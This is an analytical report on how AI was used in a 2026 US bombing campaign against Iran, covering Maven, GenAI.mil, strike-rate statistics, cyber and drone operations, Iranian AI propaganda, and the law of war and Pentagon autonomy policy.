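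GenAI.mil is a separate service for unclassified work only, meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the service, in December 2025, and the department planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the contract dispute stopped the plan to add Claude, while ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August. Both have approval for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Claude had received the same approval in June 2025, so a lack of security approval did not keep it off the service.

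| Model | Classified networks | Inside Maven | GenAI.mil (unclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Through Palantir, under a partnership announced in November 2024 | In use during the March bombing, according to press reports | Never joined |
| Grok (xAI) | Agreement in 2026 | In use by June 2026, according to Stanley | Since 31 August 2026 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Agreement in 2026 | Unclear | Since 31 August 2026 |
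| Gemini (Google) | Agreement in 2026 | Unclear | Since December 2025 |

By September, GenAI.mil had attracted more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026). The service's military version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one suggested use is filling out travel forms. A soldier who fills out those forms with it during a war is using generative AI, but not to choose targets.

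## How much of the pace of the strikes was due to AI?

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the White House accounting that Klare cites. AI probably helped analysts find and check some of those targets faster, particularly moving ones. But the opening surge drew largely on a target list that already existed, although commentators often treat the surge as proof of AI's power. Later changes in the pace followed the supply of aircraft and cheap bombs more closely than any known change in software.

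### The official counts

Every American total comes from the US government, which has released the figures without defining what counts as a target. At a briefing on 2 March, General Dan Caine put the total for the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, according to the Department of War. The total then grew more slowly. It was above 1,250 after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, and above 1,700 after 72 hours, according to Phillips (2026), *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*. Shortly before the 100-hour mark, Admiral Brad Cooper put it at nearly 2,000, Israel National News reported.

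By 10 March it had passed 5,000, according to the transcript in Small Wars Journal's *Secretary of War and CJCS, Air Force Gen. Dan Caine* (2026). Later totals appear in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), which gives the total for 6 April.

| Date | Total US targets | New targets per day since the previous count | Source |
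|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March (24 hours) | over 1,000 | 1,000 | Department of War |
| 2 March (48 hours) | over 1,250 | 250 | WDEF |
| 3 March (72 hours) | over 1,700 | 450 | Phillips |
| 10 March | over 5,000 | about 450 | Small Wars Journal |
| 13 March | over 6,000 | about 330 | Rev |
| 28 March | over 11,000 | about 330 | CENTCOM |
| 1 April | over 12,300 | about 325 | Kurdistan24 |
| 6 April | over 13,000 | about 140 | CENTCOM |

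The rates are approximate because officials rounded the totals, and the last one could easily be too low.

Hegseth described both 10 March and 13 March as the heaviest day so far. 10 March, at least, is unlikely to have set a record for targets struck, since the total rose by only about 1,000 in the next three days, roughly as much as on the first day of the war alone. On 13 March he spoke of sorties (flights by individual aircraft) and waves of bombers, which can reach a record high without the number of targets doing so.

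### The list from before the war

On the second day the number of new targets fell by three-quarters, though CENTCOM presumably still had the same software. Park writes in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that American forces began with CENTCOM's long-standing target list. The pace then eased, probably because commanders were conserving scarce long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. Caine described the first attack as the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against its targets.

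Israel's bombing of Lebanon in September 2024 also slowed after the first day. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), an analysis by a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, gives 1,600 targets for the first 24 hours of the bombing and 280 for a day later that week.

A stock of prepared targets limits how many strikes faster analysis can add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force starts a war with 3,000 targets ready, can strike 400 a day, and has analysts who can prepare 200 new ones a day. The stock shrinks by 200 a day and lasts 15 days. Until then, software that makes the analysts five times as fast adds no strikes, although it may change which targets come first. After that, it raises the daily number of strikes from 200 to only 400, because the aircraft can't strike all 1,000 targets the analysts could now prepare each day.

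On this reasoning, AI used during the war should have made the least difference on the first day and more in the later weeks. According to Park, the American pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after day 10. Aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and the original target list was probably running out. Staff needed time to identify new targets, confirm the identification and plan attacks. Faster analysis could have helped a good deal by then, but the daily rate was already less than half what it had been at the start.

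AI may also have helped to compile the target list. General Michael Kurilla championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led CENTCOM, which was using the system under him well before the war. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets during planning for a possible strike. But CENTCOM had months or years to compile the list, long enough for human analysts to have prepared 1,000 targets without Maven.

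### Aircraft, air defences and bombs

The bombing picked up again between days 7 and 10. Park attributes this to the damage to Iran's air defences, which let American aircraft fly over much of the country and drop JDAMs, satellite-guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each. One long-range missile costs as much as 35 JDAMs. On 10 March, Caine said that most of Iran's more advanced anti-aircraft missiles were no longer a factor and that fighters were moving deeper "with relative impunity".

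Software is a poor explanation for the timing of that increase unless the military also made a major change to it that week. Hegseth said on 10 March that intelligence was "more refined and better than ever", and AI may have contributed to that. But even with better intelligence, the military would have carried out fewer strikes if its aircraft had still needed to stay out of range and fire expensive missiles.

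The numbers of flights and targets rose together. In late March, Shafaq News' *US CENTCOM* reported more than 9,000 strikes and more than 9,000 combat flights. By 28 March both targets and flights had passed 11,000, and on 1 April the figures were 12,300 targets and 13,000 flights. The ratio would stay at about one target per flight if the supply of aircraft set the pace, but also if commanders ordered more flights whenever analysts gave them more targets, so the ratio alone doesn't show which happened. The flight counts are also inconsistent. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* gives a White House total of just over 10,200 air sorties for all 38 days, fewer than the combat flights CENTCOM had already counted by 1 April.

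In the 30 days before the war, according to Caine, the military moved hundreds of fighters, dozens of refuelling aircraft and two aircraft carriers towards Iran. The American campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen in 2025 was much smaller, with just over 1,000 targets in 52 days, or a little under 20 a day, according to Airwars. The military already had Maven by then, with some 20,000 users. Having Maven therefore can't explain the difference between 20 targets a day in Yemen and 340 in Iran, though it may have been necessary for the higher rate.

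The American total of 13,000 doesn't include Israeli strikes, but Hegseth's figure of 15,000 on 13 March did. Israel counted 7,600 strikes of its own in the first 13 days, according to the Long War Journal (2026). By Park's count, Israel struck more than 750 targets in the first 24 hours. Ynet's *Why Israel is now striking more targets in Iran than US* cites figures from INSS, an Israeli think tank, which imply that Israel hit about 2,800 targets while the American total rose from 2,000 to 3,000. Israel also said it had struck at least 300 defence systems in the first 100 hours, which presumably made American flights safer.

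However, Israel's campaign doesn't show how fast the strikes would have been without AI, because its air force has used AI to find targets since at least the war in Gaza. Airwars cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that before October 2023, the air force would have run out of targets of military value if it had bombed 100 to 200 a day. A system called Habsora then found new targets much faster. This is a good reason to think that AI can sustain a long campaign, because Park believes the Americans faced a shortage of targets after day 10.

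Airwars inferred from the high strike rate that AI was probably adding to American target lists as well. That is plausible, but it would be circular to use this inference as evidence that AI caused the high rate.

### The comparison with 2003

Cooper said that the first 24 hours were nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq, Bloomberg reported. This is hard to check without knowing what he was measuring. On 21 March 2003, when the main air campaign began, the American-led coalition flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties and fired hundreds of cruise missiles, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). A strike sortie can hit several targets or none, so that figure can't be compared directly with the 1,000 targets of 28 February.

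The Economist thought that the United States and Israel together had flown more offensive sorties on 28 February than the roughly 1,300 that the United States flew on the first day of serious fighting in 1991 or in 2003, Hvylya reported. This compares two air forces with one, though the American forces in the earlier wars were much larger.

Either way, the United States could plan and carry out an opening attack of roughly this size 14 years before Project Maven existed. That is strong evidence that the strikes on Iran would have been possible without AI, though Craig Jones came close to claiming otherwise in March. AI may still have made them easier to plan.

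Whether the 2003 strikes on Iraq were faster or slower than the American strikes on Iran over a whole month depends on what one counts. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an official statistical report, lists categories of aimpoints struck in 30 days that add up to 19,898, or about 663 a day. That is nearly twice the American rate in Iran. But an aimpoint is the exact spot a weapon is meant to hit, and a single factory can have several. Of the total, 15,592 aimpoints were in two categories that mostly covered attacks on Iraqi forces in the field. Pilots either patrolled a marked area and attacked units they found there, or supported coalition troops nearby. The war in Iran had no comparable ground invasion. Without those two categories, the 2003 rate falls to about 144 aimpoints a day, less than half the rate in Iran.

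CENTCOM's "targets" may be closer to individual aimpoints than to whole sites. Cooper said his forces had used just over 2,000 munitions on nearly 2,000 targets, about one each, and a large military site usually needs more than one bomb. But Caine had said on 2 March that the force had already delivered "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance, so the two men must have been counting different things.

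The coalition had about 735 fighters in 2003, including British and Australian ones. Cooper counted 200 American fighters in the first days of the Iran war, with more forces on the way. If those numbers are comparable, each fighter in 2026 accounted for more fixed targets than in 2003. AI may be part of the reason, but so are better weapons. Nearly a third of the bombs and missiles that the coalition used in 2003 were unguided, and it used about three munitions for every two aimpoints.

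Moving targets are the best place to look for an effect of AI, because nobody can list them months ahead. On 8 April, Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were dynamic targets that had emerged in real time, according to the Free Press Journal. That is about 105 a day. The Air Force report for 2003 records 156 missions against urgent targets, such as Iraqi leaders and suspected weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other dynamic targets. That is 28 a day in total, so the rate in Iran was nearly four times as high.

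This may be the strongest number in favour of AI, but only if Caine defined "dynamic" narrowly. On 24 March 2003, the coalition flew more than 800 strike sorties, 200 against planned targets and the rest against "emerging targets", according to *Coalition aircraft flew more than 1,500 sorties over Iraq* (Garamone, 2003). If Caine's "dynamic" was as broad as "emerging", the 2003 rate was far higher than the rate in Iran. Quick reaction was not new either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* reports that aircraft in 2003 sometimes hit such a target within five minutes of its detection. AI's more likely contribution is to let a smaller staff react this quickly many times a day.

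### Twenty people against two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) is the source of the well-known claim that roughly 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a team of more than 2,000 in Iraq. That team, the "time-critical targeting cell" of the 2003 war, was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history.

Her team at Georgetown University interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. In a later account, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the corps' achievement to 2022 and say that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took part in the analysis. The 2024 study doesn't give the number of targets either cell handled, the time they took or the mistakes they made, so readers can't tell what "match" means. It covers how the Army and its contractors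 built the software, and Probasco considered the details of how the software was used unsuitable for publication.

The figure of 2,000 may come from the Air Force report, which counts 1,966 people at the coalition's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. If so, the comparison with the 20 people in the exercise is unfair. The centre ran an entire air war of more than 41,000 sorties, including refuelling, transport and rescue, and pursuing urgent targets was a small part of its work. The 20 people presumably don't include the engineers, from at least 21 companies, who helped to develop the system, or the people who operate the satellites it relies on.

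The corps also did a different job under different conditions. Its exercises progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets, with no enemy shooting back. They centre on how an Army headquarters directs artillery and other weapons, rather than on the slower 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in 2003 General Tommy Franks, then the head of CENTCOM, was repeatedly frustrated by waits of three or four days for aircraft to strike a target that had become a priority. They add that only a few aircraft usually stand by for unplanned targets. Finding another launcher with software therefore doesn't mean that an aircraft is available to attack it.

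The exercise is reasonable evidence that Maven lets far fewer people do certain targeting work, but not that the software makes a hundred times as many strikes possible. The benchmark of 1,000 decisions an hour, which Probasco also reported, was a rate Army leaders hoped to reach, not a measured result.

### The tenfold and fivefold claims

The other well-known figures come from the NGA, the agency that supplied Maven's computer-vision models. According to CSIS, an unnamed NGA official told Manson for her book that computer vision had increased the speed of targeting tenfold and that language models had increased it another fivefold. Hvylya, drawing on a WIRED excerpt from the book, gives the same claim in targets per day, rising from fewer than 100 at first to 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with language models.

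American forces struck an average of 340 targets a day in Iran, about 7 percent of the 5,000 figure, and even on the first day they reached only a fifth of it. The figure can therefore describe, at most, how many targets people using the software could process. If they could process 5,000 a day, something other than a shortage of targets held the campaign to 340. If Park is right that the campaign slowed partly because the list ran out, the supply of properly checked targets must have been much smaller than 5,000 a day. In either case, the figure doesn't show that language models led to five times as many strikes.

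The starting figure of 100 is also doubtful. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven, but in 2003 the coalition averaged more than 100 aimpoints a day, even excluding attacks on forces in the field. The official may have meant the output of one team or one kind of analysis, in which case the gains could be real but would not apply to a whole air campaign. Stanley's sworn statement about Grok has a similar weakness, because Stanley claims greater efficiency but does not say how many targets the same staff could have handled without the model.

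### The data that would separate the causes

The most useful record would be a daily count of approved targets still waiting to be struck. Faster targeting can't have added many strikes if hundreds of targets were always waiting, but it could have if the list ran short while armed aircraft stood ready. CENTCOM would also have to say how many aircraft were fit to fly each day, what weapons they carried and how many returned with bombs they could have dropped.

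For each target, researchers would need to know when a sensor first recorded the object, whether a person or a model detected it first, and when an analyst confirmed it, a commander approved it and a weapon hit it. Maven tracks targets through these stages, so it may already hold many of these times, which would also show how long people spent on review. Simply comparing targets found by AI with those found by people would still be misleading if AI mostly found the easy ones.

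A better test would compare work with and without a tool, for example if a computer-vision feed failed for a day or one team received a new language tool a week before another. If approved targets per hour of staff work dropped during the failure, while the weather, the available aircraft and the kinds of target stayed much the same, the size of the drop would be a fair estimate of the feed's contribution. The records would also have to include the targets that analysts rejected and the approvals that later proved wrong, because a tool that produces five times as many suggestions can leave analysts with more work and few extra targets if most of the suggestions are bad.

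## Was AI used in cyber, space, electronic warfare and drone defence?

Outside targeting, the best documented American use of AI in the war is a tool that passed warnings about Iranian threats to aircrews within seconds. American commanders have confirmed cyber and space operations against Iran, but did not credit AI in their main account of them. Whether attack drones and drone defences used AI depends partly on what counts as AI, because such weapons relied on simpler automation long before today's models existed.

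### Cyber and space operations

Caine gave that account on 2 March, the third day of the war, in a briefing that the Department of War transcribed. He said the "first movers" were Cyber Command and Space Command, which run American military operations in computer networks and in orbit. Their job was "disrupting and degrading and blinding" Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond as the air attack began. He said they had disrupted communications and sensor networks across the region, left Iran unable to see, coordinate or respond effectively, and since kept working to "disrupt, disorient, and confuse the enemy".

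Eleven days later, Hegseth spoke of "blinding, confusing and deceiving" the enemy. Caine had already used two of these verbs, so Hegseth was probably describing mostly the same operations. On 2 March neither man mentioned AI in his prepared statement or his answers to reporters. Hegseth ended a list of American weapons with "classified effects", which he did not explain. CENTCOM had also alluded to "special capabilities" that it could not yet disclose, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth, Caine Offer Details On Iran Strike Campaign* (2026). Either phrase could refer to a cyber attack, a new jammer or something else, with or without AI.

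The word "effectively" also makes Caine's description of the results imprecise. In the same briefing, he said air defences had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles, and Hegseth said one weapon had got through and hit a fortified operations centre. Iranian crews could evidently still launch, perhaps because some communications survived or because they had their orders in advance. The disruption may have made their attacks less coordinated, but Caine gave no measure of this effect.

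AI can help with most stages of a cyber attack. Attackers have to find a way into a network, work out how it is arranged, and write software that will run on its particular machines. A language model can search code for flaws, adapt an existing attack program, and translate and summarise stolen technical documents. Much of this work comes early, so if Cyber Command was ready to act before the first bombs fell, it had probably prepared its access well in advance, and any help from AI could have come weeks or months before the war.

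General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, later called its part in Epic Fury a prime example of combining cyber with other military operations, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). This confirms that the command took part but not which tools it used. The Pentagon's cyber policy chief, who testified with him, was warning about foreign hackers such as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon when she called AI "a powerful force multiplier" that adds speed, scale and sophistication to attacks, according to New Kerala's *US Cyber and Special Ops Now Central to Modern Warfare*.

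In space operations, much of the useful AI is on the ground. Computer vision can search satellite pictures, which is one of Maven's uses, and other models can help distinguish the heat of a missile launch from a gas flare or decide which satellite should photograph which place. These uses help American forces see, but jamming a satellite link to stop Iran from seeing depends more on transmitting a strong enough signal at the right frequency than on AI. Caine did not say which methods Space Command used.

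### Electronic warfare

AI could help more with jamming radars. A conventional receiver identifies a radar by measuring the frequency, length and spacing of its pulses and comparing them with a library of known radars. If the enemy changes the pattern, or has kept a radar switched off until the war, there may be no match. A model trained on many signals can still group the new radar with similar ones and suggest a way to jam it. The system can then check whether the radar has lost track of the aircraft and, if not, try another method. A wrong guess is dangerous because the crew may wrongly believe they are hidden.

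Caine said the first wave of more than 100 aircraft included "electronic attack", so it almost certainly involved some jamming, but he gave no details of the equipment. The new sources of intercepted signals that Stanley mentioned to Congress in May are for listening to the enemy, not jamming. Some of the AI for listening was apparently still to come, since Stanley said planned regional computing centres would be particularly useful for tuning models to regional data, including local dialects in CENTCOM's intercepts.

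Hegseth discussed AI again at a Senate hearing at the end of April, saying its advantage "applies to any number of capabilities", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). He gave two examples, targeting cycles and "domain awareness", which roughly means knowing what is where. Both are closer to the intelligence sorting CENTCOM had described than to blinding or deceiving an enemy.

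### The tool that "saved a lot of aircraft"

On 12 May, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked four special operations commanders how they were using AI in warfare "today, not like as a future thing". Only Lieutenant General Conley of the Air Force gave an example from Iran, according to the hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The Army's commander said his biggest use of AI was predicting when helicopters would need maintenance. The Marine commander talked about exercises in the Pacific.

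Conley said a "small team" of his had built its tool after realising, on the first day of the war, that MQ-9 Reapers (large armed drones flown by crews on the ground) and other aircraft were in danger. American intelligence might detect, for example, an air defence radar that had just been switched on. The report could be top secret because its details would reveal how the United States had collected it, but the crew who needed the warning worked with information at the lower level of secret. Someone therefore had to remove the sensitive details before passing on the rest, which took 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said AI bots now did this and put the warning in the cockpit within two to three seconds of the detection.

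A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in the time the old process took, but only about 250 metres in three seconds.

To get this speed, the team put people "on the loop instead of in the process the whole time". People supervise the system and can step in, but nobody can read a top secret report, check the edited version and approve it in three seconds. This makes Conley's tool one of the clearest public cases in the war of AI acting without a person approving each output, but the output is a warning, and the crew still decide what to do about it. The bots could leave in a detail that exposes a source, or get the threat's position wrong. Conley didn't give error rates or say what kind of AI the bots used. If the reports came in a fixed format, a simple program could copy only the threat's type and position, whereas free text would better suit a language model.

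Conley told the senators "we have data" indicating that the tool had saved a lot of aircraft over the previous 60 days, but he did not present it. Counting how often crews turned away after a warning would overstate the number saved, because some of those aircraft would have escaped without one. Comparing losses per flight before and after the tool arrived would be better, provided the comparison allowed for the bombing of Iran's air defences, which also made flying safer.

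The tool's exact arrival date is unclear. Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) dates its use to the first day, but according to the transcript, that was when the team recognised the danger. Conley's 60 days, taken literally, go back only to 13 March. The article also reports that "nine crew members" used the bots, which is probably a mishearing of "an MQ-9 crew".

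The US lost many aircraft despite the tool. By mid-May, hostile fire had brought down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack plane, and Iran had reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers. That left about 135, according to Air Force Times, so roughly one Reaper in seven was gone, and each costs up to $50 million to replace. These losses don't refute Conley, because there might have been more without the warnings, but they show that quick warnings were far from enough to protect a slow-flying drone. In November, The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* said the tool had made American crews safer, but it based this on Conley's own testimony.

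Conley mentioned a second tool, which helps analysts process drone video and share their findings across the intelligence agencies in seconds instead of hours. Conley (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, made the broader claim that the tool cut the time "from detection to engagement" from hours to seconds. That very likely excludes the attack itself, since a missile or bomb usually takes longer than that to reach its target.

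Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, also built tools during the war. Its data and AI chief, Ryan Samuelson, put data scientists in its operations centre, where they produced about 33 apps in the first two weeks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. One app searched incoming State Department cables for matters that could affect transport, such as restrictions on flying over a country, and summarised them for the command's political adviser. Another summarised the past day's movements and delays for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that Samuelson said used to take four or five people hours. The apps included dashboards, some of which may not have used AI. But Samuelson's specific accounts suggest that ordinary office work was among the easiest places to put AI to use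 quickly.

### Attack drones

LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone made by SpektreWorks, has attracted more questions about AI than any other American drone. Such a drone doesn't need AI to reach its target. An autopilot can follow a route entered before launch, using satellite navigation and motion sensors to correct its course. Conventional engineering can also help it resist jamming, for example with an antenna that filters out signals from the jammer's direction. The drone would be using AI if a trained model recognised the ground below from camera images or picked out the target at the end of the flight. Drones that coordinate their movements in a swarm can likewise follow a few fixed rules about spacing or use a trained model to divide up the targets.

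At a hearing on 5 March, Senator Mark Kelly tried to find out which of these applied to LUCAS. He said that the drones used in Iran had "documented autonomous anti-jamming" and, he believed, some ability to swarm, and asked whether AI was assisting in targeting decisions. Major General Steven Marks replied that he could not go into detail in an open hearing and offered a classified briefing, according to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, a release from Kelly's office. Marks was well placed to know because he directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the American small drone industrial base* (2026)), but his answer neither confirmed nor denied that the drones used AI. In May, Stanley described the Pentagon's Swarm Forge project, for semi-autonomous swarms, as still in testing, which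 makes it less likely that LUCAS had advanced swarming in March, though it may have had a simpler kind.

GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes Caine as saying at a briefing that American drones and other systems were "incorporated with smart AI aspects". This would be the most direct official statement on the matter, but the words are not in the 2 March transcript, and the article does not say which briefing it means. It also reports that CENTCOM carried out the first 900 strikes with LUCAS drones in 12 hours. By Caine's account, however, the opening attack involved Tomahawk missiles, ground-launched weapons and more than 100 aircraft, so LUCAS drones can have carried out only some of those strikes.

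Reapers, which human pilots fly remotely, played a larger documented part. Conley said that their crews had destroyed hundreds of targets, and he credited the crews' ingenuity.

### Drone defence

The hardest part of stopping a small drone is often recognising it in time. A trained model can combine radar, camera images and any radio signals to classify the object, and software can then suggest a weapon to use against it. But air defence was highly automated before machine learning became common. A conventional program can calculate where an incoming missile will land, rank the threats and even fire, using rules that engineers wrote in advance. A quick interception is therefore poor evidence that AI was involved.

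On 2 March, Caine said that American systems had proved effective against one-way attack drones, and attributed each interception to training, readiness and technology in general. The Washington Institute's article says that Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril, integrated sensor data in the war to support "situational awareness and autonomous operations". That could include drone defence, but the article doesn't say so.

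Better recognition would not solve the cost problem that Stanley stressed to Congress. He called it "a losing equation" to fire a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone. AI can save some missiles by showing which drones are heading for something worth defending, but the defender still needs a cheap way to shoot those down. Slotkin said that the United States had been asking Ukrainians to help train its forces in counter-drone technology. Ukraine has had years of practice against Iranian-designed drones.

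Defenders must also avoid shooting at their own side. Three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait on the night before Caine's briefing. He said only that enemy fire was not the cause, and Air Force Times later attributed the losses to friendly fire. Neither account mentions AI, but such an error is a reason to test how often any automatic system misidentifies aircraft, as well as how fast it works.

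### Iran's use of AI

Iran's clearest uses of AI were in hacking and propaganda. Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on such threats, concludes in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) that AI mostly made existing methods faster. According to Google, for example, one Iranian group used Google's Gemini model to write and debug hacking tools and to invent a persona that would appeal to a particular victim. In April, hackers probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script for deleting databases in an attack on an American vehicle-tracking service.

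The propaganda reached far more people. On 1 March, as Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, a fake video of the ship on fire circulated online. The security firm Cyabra traced over 40 million views of AI-generated scenes of American grief and military failure to 47 fake accounts. A group called Explosive Media could make a two-minute film mocking Trump with Lego-style figures in about a day. It describes itself as independent but told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. View counts don't show how many people believed any of this or changed their minds.

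There is much less evidence of Iranian AI on the battlefield. In June 2025, Ukrainian specialists took apart an Iranian-designed drone used by Russia and found an Nvidia AI computer and a thermal camera, which let it find targets without satellite navigation. Russia reportedly supplied drone parts to Iran in 2026, so Iran may have had something similar. But Recorded Future found no public report of such components in any Iranian drone shot down between 28 February and 1 June. Iranian commanders mentioned AI only as a target in their wartime statements about strikes. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the first days of the war.

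## Who decides on a strike, and what do law and policy require?

In the US military, a commander, or an officer the commander has authorized, decides whether to carry out a strike. That person has the same legal duties whether a computer or a human analyst proposed the target. But neither the law of war nor the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons specifies how much checking must come before approval, and most of the dispute about human control is about how much there should be.

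### The duties that apply to any strike

Military lawyers group the main duties under distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means attacking only military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Objects can gain or lose this status, for example when soldiers set up a command post in a school or move out of a barracks.

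Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand rather than the actual result, so an attack that unexpectedly kills many civilians may still be lawful. Software can estimate how many people are likely to be in a building at night, but there is no agreed way to weigh harm to them against the value of destroying a missile depot, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

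The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. A crew that has found a launcher about to fire may have only minutes, while planners may have had months to study a factory. Faster software can make the duty more demanding, because a check that was impractical when it took a day may be feasible when it takes a minute.

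A mistake is not automatically a violation. Lawyers ask whether the decision was reasonable given the information the commander had or could feasibly have obtained. A commander who relied on a computer's label could defend the decision if the system had a good record with similar targets and nothing contradicted the label. That defence would be much weaker if the commander knew the underlying data was old and had time to order a new image.

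### Where the American obligations come from

The most detailed treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so the treaty itself binds none of them. They are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally required. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as part of that law, though it disputes some of the protocol's wording. It is also a party to the Hague Regulations and the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect hospitals, the wounded and prisoners, among others.

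Domestic rules implement these duties. Pentagon policy requires the armed forces to follow the law of war in every armed conflict. Military courts can try service members under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and the War Crimes Act of 1996 makes some serious violations federal crimes. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, the duties of distinction and proportionality fall on people rather than weapons. Under guidance added in 2023, commanders should also presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual doesn't set a confidence score at which a computer's label would be enough to overcome that presumption.

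The United States also defines military objectives more broadly than many other countries do. Its definition includes some objects that sustain the enemy's ability to wage war, such as oil facilities whose exports fund the war. Two armed forces could therefore use identical software, make no factual errors, and still produce different lists of lawful targets.

None of these rules expressly requires a person to approve each strike. Cooper's promise in March that humans would always make the final decision described how CENTCOM operates. The specific American rule on human judgement is in Pentagon policy.

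### Directive 3000.09

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The version in force when the bombing of Iran began was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate".

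It defines two kinds of weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds need realistic testing, controls that trained operators can easily understand, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

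The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before use. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base against a sudden missile attack, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) argues that people may satisfy the standard of human judgement through broader decisions about where and how to use a weapon, without choosing each target.

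Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, an operator had "always been in the loop" whenever the military used autonomous functions, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive does not require this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The military may still keep a person in the loop in practice, but a commander could change that more easily than a written rule.

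### Why the directive does not settle the case of Maven

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven does not fire weapons, so the Pentagon could argue that the directive does not apply to it.

The directive could also be read as covering Maven. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel, so Maven could be part of the same system as the missile it helps to aim. Even then, Maven would not need senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and the directive's definition of them expressly includes software that identifies potential targets, points them out to operators or prioritises targets that an operator has already selected, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. Maven would, however, have to meet the directive's requirements for testing and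 for auditable technology.

Under the directive's definition of selection, an operator can't select "all missile launchers", because a general class of targets is not a specific group. But an officer who receives a list of 100 particular launchers and approves them all after a minute has arguably selected every one. Who chose the targets therefore matters much more under the directive than how carefully that person looked at the evidence.

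CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but the Pentagon would have to decide which parts to include. Maven also tracks supplies and budgets, and putting every update to a logistics tool through a full weapons review would be a poor use of testers' time. A narrower rule could cover only functions that propose, rank or describe targets. A July analysis in Just Security recommended tightening the directive's definitions rather than replacing them, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

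### Changes in 2026

On 5 June, two months after the heaviest bombing ended, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but there is no clear public record of a new version.

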